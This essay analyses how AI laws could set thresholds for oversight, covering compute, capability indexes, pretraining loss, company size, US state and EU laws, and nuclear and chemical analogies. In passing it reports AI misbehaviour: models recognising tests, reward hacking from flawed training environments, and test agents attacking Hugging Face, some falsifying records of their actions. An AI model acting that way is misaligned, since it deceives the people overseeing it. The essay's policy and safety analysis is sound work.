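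The evidence supports very different estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

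The choice of trend matters as much as the choice of measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That change would have fallen just short of a threshold set at a doubling of the rate of improvement.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have been catching up on reinforcement learning rather than benefiting from AI researchers. Anthropic's pace is about double its own earlier pace, but the increase is much smaller when measured against OpenAI's pace after 2024.

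METR, by contrast, guesses that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. Both explanations could be partly right. According to an early result from a new test, reported in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, AI cannot yet automate AI research. That does not rule out a large speed-up, because people can work much faster with a tool that could not replace them. A regulator would have to decide whether to base the threshold on how much AI speeds up research or on whether it can replace researchers.

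### Thresholds relative to the best models

A relative threshold covers any model close in capability to the best existing one. A testing body gives every leading model the same tests and applies the duties to those scoring within a set distance of the highest score. Nobody has to know in advance which ability is dangerous, and the number of covered models should stay manageable.

The rule works only if the testers know which model is best. 机器之心 reports scores for released and unreleased models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Suppose a law covered every model that scored no more than five points below the best:

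| Model | Score | Covered if the best released model sets the line | Covered if unreleased models count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic internal, November | 186.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic internal, September | 181.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | No | No |

If the threshold were based on unreleased models, the law would cover none of the released models in the table, but if unreleased models were excluded, a company's best internal model would not affect the threshold. The comparison between companies is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

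A relative threshold also releases models from oversight as better ones appear, even though the older models are just as dangerous. In June 2026 the US government was worried enough about Fable 5 to restrict access to it. By November, Fable 5 would have fallen outside this rule on either reading. That is acceptable if the aim is to study unfamiliar abilities, but not if it is to keep a known dangerous ability away from criminals.

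### Scores on a general index

A law could instead set a fixed score on a general index. An independent body would run many benchmarks, combine the results into one number, and apply the duties to any model above the line. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

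P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from all the available results.

The estimate has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.34 to 148.51. The model would clearly be above a threshold of 145 and below one of 149, but nobody could say with confidence whether it was above or below 147. The interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is wider, from 151.54 to 158.38, so a wider range of thresholds would leave its status unclear.

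A legislature has to decide in advance how to treat a model whose interval straddles the line. It could cover only models whose whole interval is above the line, but a developer could then avoid oversight by running fewer tests, which would widen the interval. Covering every model whose interval reaches the line would give developers a reason to test more, but would also lead to some unnecessary inspections. This second rule is easier to justify when crossing the line brings an inspection than when it brings a ban.

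The law would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. Anthropic's internal version gives o3 a score of 149, about two points higher than Epoch AI's. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the index, explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If the threshold were 148, the choice of version could determine whether a model such as o3 was covered.

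### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Testers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p). If the model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is about 0.69, and if it always gives 80%, its loss is about 0.22. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as e raised to the power of the loss.

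In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed loss values for a series of OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that a modern model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that methods for particular skills mostly make use of that intelligence.

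His proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is for developers to agree on a first limit based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

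Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the loss of OpenAI's models reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to become better at recognising tests. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732.

That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost a year and a half. The measurements come from a small set of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a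 concern that the sudden change could be a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

Companies would have to agree how to measure loss before they could all use one number. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

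### Kaplan's objections and counter-proposal

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

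**Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 shows the reverse problem:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

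A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), thinks loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most.

**Developers could easily make the loss look worse.** According to 机器之心, they could change how training ends, add other training objectives, or use test data in a format the model is not used to. Reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product, and customers do not care about loss. By contrast, to lower a model's score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result.

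Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a developer that had changed its training objective for a plausible technical reason.

**A limit could push companies towards riskier training.** If developers could not improve pretraining, they might apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. A mistake in even one can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

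Kaplan also compared four Claude models that had gone through the second stage of training at the same time. In an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the most capable, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise when it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

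OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models doing the monitoring will improve too.

The disagreement depends partly on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing when running a model. If that still holds, further progress under a loss limit would soon become very expensive for companies. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit might not hold back progress for long.

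They still favour OpenAI's proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because an incomplete limit would gain some time and companies could improve it later. Their other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, so progress could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for internal models. Companies would also observe a waiting period for new internal models, like the one Amodei proposed.

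Kaplan's objections are stronger against a limit on development than against a trigger for oversight. A company that had to stop development at a given loss would have much more reason to manipulate the figure or switch to heavier reinforcement learning than one that only had to admit an inspector. Even so, a loss trigger would need a second test to catch models like o3.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

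In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems, and that repairing flaws became a bigger problem than finding them.

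Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was less clear. AISI's testing supported the judgement that the model was unusually capable. AISI reported in April that the model had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later evaluation gave 6 of 10, though chance alone could explain the difference.

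No written cyber threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model, because the company had dropped that category from its safety plan two months earlier. Supporters of self-regulation can cite the case as evidence that a developer will give up sales when it finds a serious danger. But the outcome depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement, and a competitor with the same test results could have released its model to everyone without breaking a rule.

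The public soon got access to a model of this kind anyway, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with added safeguards. 机器之心 gives both the restricted model and Fable 5 a pretraining loss of 0.250. The matching figures fit the argument that the duties a threshold triggers should depend on who can use a model and which safeguards it has, though they don't prove that the two models were equally good at hacking.

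### Whether a capability test comes too late

A test after training can be early enough to guard against misuse by the public, as the Mythos case shows, provided the developer waits for the result before release. But it comes too late to prompt better security before training, and thieves could steal the weights during testing. Testing can also cause harm, as when agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face.

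A regulator can use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which training runs to watch. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run. The regulator would then need some other early sign, such as test results from a partly trained model or the model's loss before reinforcement learning.

Earlier models can provide a warning too. In the 32-step cyber test, no model completed the whole attack before April 2026, but the average number of steps Anthropic's models completed had risen from 11 in November to 16 in February. A warning threshold at half the steps would have alerted a regulator about two months before Mythos Preview completed the attack. The regulator could then have required the developer to secure its next training run, even though its existing model was still below the main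 threshold.

The gap between the warning line and the main line has to be larger than the improvement from one model to the next. On Anthropic's index, the best internal model in November scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. If the main line had been at 185 and the warning line at 180, no released Claude model would have reached either. Anthropic's internal model from September would have passed the warning line two months before the November model passed the main line, so the warning would have worked only if the company had to report the scores of unreleased models.

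## Company size, and how current laws combine the tests

A developer-size test applies to the company, whereas a compute total or a test score describes a model. The company has duties once its revenue or research spending passes a set figure, whatever its latest model can do. The American laws on frontier AI use size only as a second test, after compute, but some legal scholars would put it first.

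### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a size test. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The paper describes possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, but takes no position on how heavy the duties should be.

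One of their reasons is that lawmakers would have to settle several questions before anyone could count compute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version, so lawmakers must decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If future models keep learning while customers use them, every use might add to the training total. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a much smaller model using that design, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the smaller model is covered too. States could answer these questions differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in another with the same threshold.

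Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to triggers based on dangerous abilities, because such triggers would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Under a size test, a company has the same duties whatever it finds.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a new training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build powerful models. It might also own a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Using the two together could create a serious risk that neither poses alone, and regulators could miss it if the rules had them examine one model at a time.

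American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, but it regulates medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this makes sense because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, while a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. AI companies keep changing their systems after release, so they resemble banks more than drug makers in this respect.

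A size test also avoids having to define a new model. A law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how large an update must be to count as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on important new abilities in any system it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. These reports would cover internal models without a separate rule.

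### The proposed measure

The sample text in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a threshold for training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems.

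Including planned spending lets oversight start much earlier than a revenue test would. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion in January 2027, plans to spend half of it that year, and has its first revenue, $600 million, in 2028. The sample rule would cover it from the start of 2027. California's law counts a company as large only if its revenue passed $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so the laboratory would not count as large until January 2029. It could build and use several generations of models in those two years.

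However, research spending is harder to check than revenue. A company that runs both a search engine and an AI laboratory in the same data centres has to decide how much of the cost to count as AI research, and it could choose a method that keeps the figure low.

### Objections to a size test

A small company could build a dangerous model, for example by adapting an existing one to biology for a few million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a size test would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They would still want a size test for the leading companies, where they expect new kinds of risk to appear first. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Restricting who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

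This is a serious limit of size tests. Like a threshold set relative to the best models, they are better suited to studying new dangers than to keeping criminals from exploiting known ones.

The opposite complaint is that a large company may build only harmless models. The sample definition partly addresses this by excluding narrow systems, so a bank that spent $1 billion on detecting fraud would have no duties, though a company that spent the same amount on mediocre general-purpose models would. If compliance cost that company $5 million a year, it would add half a percent to its research spending, which seems tolerable. Requiring approval for every model would be much harder to justify. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that wide use creates its own risks. If hundreds of millions of people and many government agencies depend on one system, an attack that makes it malfunction could do great damage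 even if the model could never design a weapon.

Companies could also restructure to stay under the line. One that spends $1.8 billion might divide the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious when the law covers so few companies. American labour and banking law already treats companies under common control as one in some circumstances, and the state laws add together the revenues of such companies. Two independent companies that shared their research under a contract would be harder to deal with, since neither controls the other.

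### The laws compared

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

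The table uses the text of California's law from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's amended law from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Senate-passed version of Illinois's SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
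|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can contest | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Company test | None | Strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Duties of every covered developer | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Same, but within 72 hours | Same, but within 72 hours |
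| Extra duties of large developers | None | Publish and follow a safety plan | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Internal use | Mainly reaches models put on the EU market | Large developers send the state risk summaries, usually every three months | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Same, on a schedule the state accepts |
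| Who can change the compute line | European Commission | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |

The EU's law classifies models by compute but allows exceptions based on capability. Under Article 51, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The think tank Third Way says the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, case by case, based on its capabilities.

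South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties above a compute threshold. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without a new law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, including those of the EU and the three states. All nine call for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. The paper found much less agreement about which models and harms to cover. The EU regime covers more models than any state law and more harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

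The three state laws are so similar that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as a single coherent regime that brings American regulation closer to the EU's. Other states may complicate this. Connecticut has adopted SB 5, which also regulates frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and Michigan and Massachusetts have bills in earlier stages. But the shared approach has support from some who usually prefer lighter regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, which opposes requiring approval before release, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

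### Audits and registration

The states differ most clearly on outside audits. CSIS reports that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York dropped one after fierce opposition. Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

In the Senate's version, these audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

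The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass, though outsiders would at least learn whether it had followed that plan.

New York comes closer to a register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement lists the developer's main owners and a contact who will answer the state's questions. The law does not let the state reject a company because its models look dangerous, so the requirement is much lighter than a licence. The office in charge is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, the industries that Ball and Ramakrishnan take as their model. The office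 can also add reporting duties by regulation, such as requiring more information after an incident.

### Internal use, incidents and fines

All three state laws cover some internal use of models, but mostly without public disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so it could use a stronger one internally for a year without publishing anything about it. During that year, a large developer would send summaries of its own catastrophic risk assessments to the state, but these summaries are exempt from public records laws. The safety plan must also explain how the company decides whether to make extensive internal use of a model.

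The plans cover less than Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. California requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights, but the list of required subjects does not mention training methods. A company could therefore leave out how it protects those methods, the kind of secret whose theft worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. California law counts four kinds:

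- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not come close to that. It could have qualified only under the fourth description, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Some agents worked out how to falsify records of their actions, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. A company might therefore not have to report a similar attack even if the compute threshold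 were much lower.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 for each day without a required disclosure statement. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

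Under California and New York law, smaller frontier developers must publish reports and disclose incidents, but they do not face these fines because the penalty sections cover only large developers. A California employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a developer of either size.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that three organisations work on general-purpose AI:

- A rich company earns $2 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI research. It trains efficiently, so its largest run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, yet its best model is as capable as any in the world.
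- A start-up earns $40 million a year and spends $300 million on research. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A university downloads an open model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and uses 10^22 more to adapt it for research on proteins.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
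| Start-up | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | No |
| University | No, if only for research | No | No | Probably not | No |

The state laws therefore place more obligations on the start-up than on the rich company, even though the rich company has the better model and far more money. The revenue test cannot correct this, because it applies only to developers that have already exceeded the compute threshold. The example is plausible, since Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, though others may have exceeded that amount. The rich company's model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the company could not honestly claim that the model was less capable than the leading ones.

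California includes the original training run in a model's total compute, so the university's adapted model has more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP and counts as a frontier model. But under the law, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and the university has used only a tiny fraction of that. New York has the same definition. The Illinois Senate's wording is less clear about whether the developer must have used all the compute itself. The EU law exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

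Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so if one trained its own model above 10^26 FLOP, California's revenue test would make it a large frontier developer, with the same duties as a leading AI company. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. California has no such exemption, even though SB 53 creates a group to plan a public computing cluster for researchers, provided the legislature funds it.

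A legislature could cover both the rich company and the start-up by connecting the two tests with "or", so that the rule applied to anyone with a model above 10^26 FLOP or more than $1 billion in research spending. A rule that required both would cover neither company. The "or" rule would also reach some rich companies with unremarkable models, but reporting would cost them little.

### Changing the line

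American legislators put their thresholds in the statutes, so only another law can change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Suppose legislators adopted its first recommendation and the change took effect a year later. At the recent pace, training methods might by then have become six times as efficient, so a threshold that was right when the department proposed it would already be too high.

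The law also directs the department to prefer a definition that is simple, that lets developers know before training whether the law will cover them, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than measured capability, which nobody knows until the model exists. Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, while outsiders have often misjudged compute. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

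The EU can move faster because the Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the law lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The drawback for developers is that an official could bring them under the law with less public debate. The power to designate individual models adds to the uncertainty, but it is the only part of these four laws that could cover a dangerous model trained with very little compute.

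### Whether the numbers have a technical basis

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in August 2026 that neither the American nor the European definition has a strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The think tank cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful the rule's designers had in mind. It says the extra reporting and audits burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

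Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that no research shows models to be especially dangerous above 10^26 FLOP, but they point out that laws often use rough substitutes for what lawmakers want to measure. A threshold is better judged by how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it includes. By that standard, the growing number of models above the threshold is a smaller problem for now than efficient models below it, because a few large companies may build most of the covered models.

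The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would address the case of the rich company in the example but give less early warning.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues suggest that how California carries out its law may matter as much as its wording. In their November 2026 report, they identify early choices that will shape the state's approach for years, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. They still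 consider the law a critical first step because the evidence it produces can guide later rules. That benefit depends on reports coming from the companies with the most advanced models, so the choice of who must file them affects what the state can learn.

### Federal bills and state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), and it uses the same 10^26 threshold.

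On 23 July they introduced a bill that grew out of this work, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that rise with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and the largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules and could adjust the 10^26 threshold as technology changed. The bill would therefore not cover the rich company at first, but the under secretary could correct that without waiting for Congress.

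Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the differences between states.

Disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws has held up legislation for years. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones. Londoño called for a single federal statute in response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. CSIS instead sees the states as useful places to test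 AI laws, because their more demanding proposals failed while more modest ones became law and gave Congress something to copy.

A single national rule would reduce duplicate reporting, but any mistake in its threshold would affect the whole country. If Congress fixed the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and barred states from setting their own, no state could lower it to cover more efficient models. Overriding state law is easier to defend when the federal regulator can change the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

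The states have already prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though the developer would still have to send New York a copy of each report. The Illinois Senate's version would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. California's SB 53 also overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, much as the White House wants to override state rules.

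## Whether different countries could agree on a capacity-based trigger

A national law can do little to control a developer that trains its models abroad and sells them elsewhere. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have chosen training compute as a trigger without negotiating a treaty, which suggests that governments with different legal traditions can accept one. But none of them can inspect a laboratory in China. The United States and China have most of the world's frontier developers, so a shared trigger would matter most if both countries accepted it.

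### The case for a shared line

The idea goes back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It suggested that the world would probably need an agency to oversee the most powerful AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used a model. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say, and projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

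The proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because its leaders thought that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies and did not need such oversight. But the proposal's division of labour remains the main argument for a capacity-based trigger shared by different countries. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", a standard that no American or European government would adopt. A limit on FLOP does not depend on such values or single out any country, company or use, so a government could accept it without conceding anything about speech, religion or policing.

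A high threshold also affects few organisations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, since hardly anyone else can afford a frontier training run. Most countries have no such company, so their governments could sign an agreement without restricting anyone at home, at least until many more models passed the threshold.

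Negotiators may find it easier to agree on a number, such as 10^26 operations, than on a description of a dangerous ability. U.S. companies already define a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks in different ways, and governments would have to settle on one definition in several languages. The number means the same in every language, though governments would still have to decide which operations to count.

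Countries can also treat a shared threshold as a minimum. Suppose country A licenses every frontier model, country B requires only a published safety plan, and country C has no AI law. They could agree to notify one another whenever a company plans a training run above 10^26 FLOP and to report serious incidents involving the resulting model. A would keep its licences, B would change little, and C would have to set up a small office. The agreement would do little for a company in A that feared losing ground to competitors in B and C, because those competitors would still have much lighter duties.

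### Thresholds for chemicals and nuclear material

Governments have agreed on numerical thresholds for dangerous technologies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make many chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. If a plant makes more than a certain amount of one of these chemicals in a year, its government must declare the plant, and above a higher amount international inspectors can visit it routinely.

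| Chemical | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, a drug that incapacitates people in tiny doses | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton, a pesticide related to nerve agents | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and ingredient of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds are lowest for the chemicals that are most dangerous in small amounts. Governments also have to declare what their plants expect to make in the coming year, much as a compute threshold can apply to a planned training run. An AI agreement could likewise set separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, for example by requiring a declaration above 10^25 FLOP and allowing inspection above 10^26 FLOP.

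The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is enough to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. A country under full safeguards has to account for nearly all its nuclear material, including smaller amounts. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how closely to check a site and how quickly they need to notice a theft. For fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the traditional goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

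These systems work because chemicals and plutonium are physical substances. Inspectors can weigh a container, analyse a sample, attach a seal and check later whether anyone has broken it. A finished training run leaves behind records that the developer controls and weights that the developer can copy. Counting a country's training runs therefore puts no limit on how many copies of a model it could use, unlike counting its plutonium, which limits how many bombs it could make.

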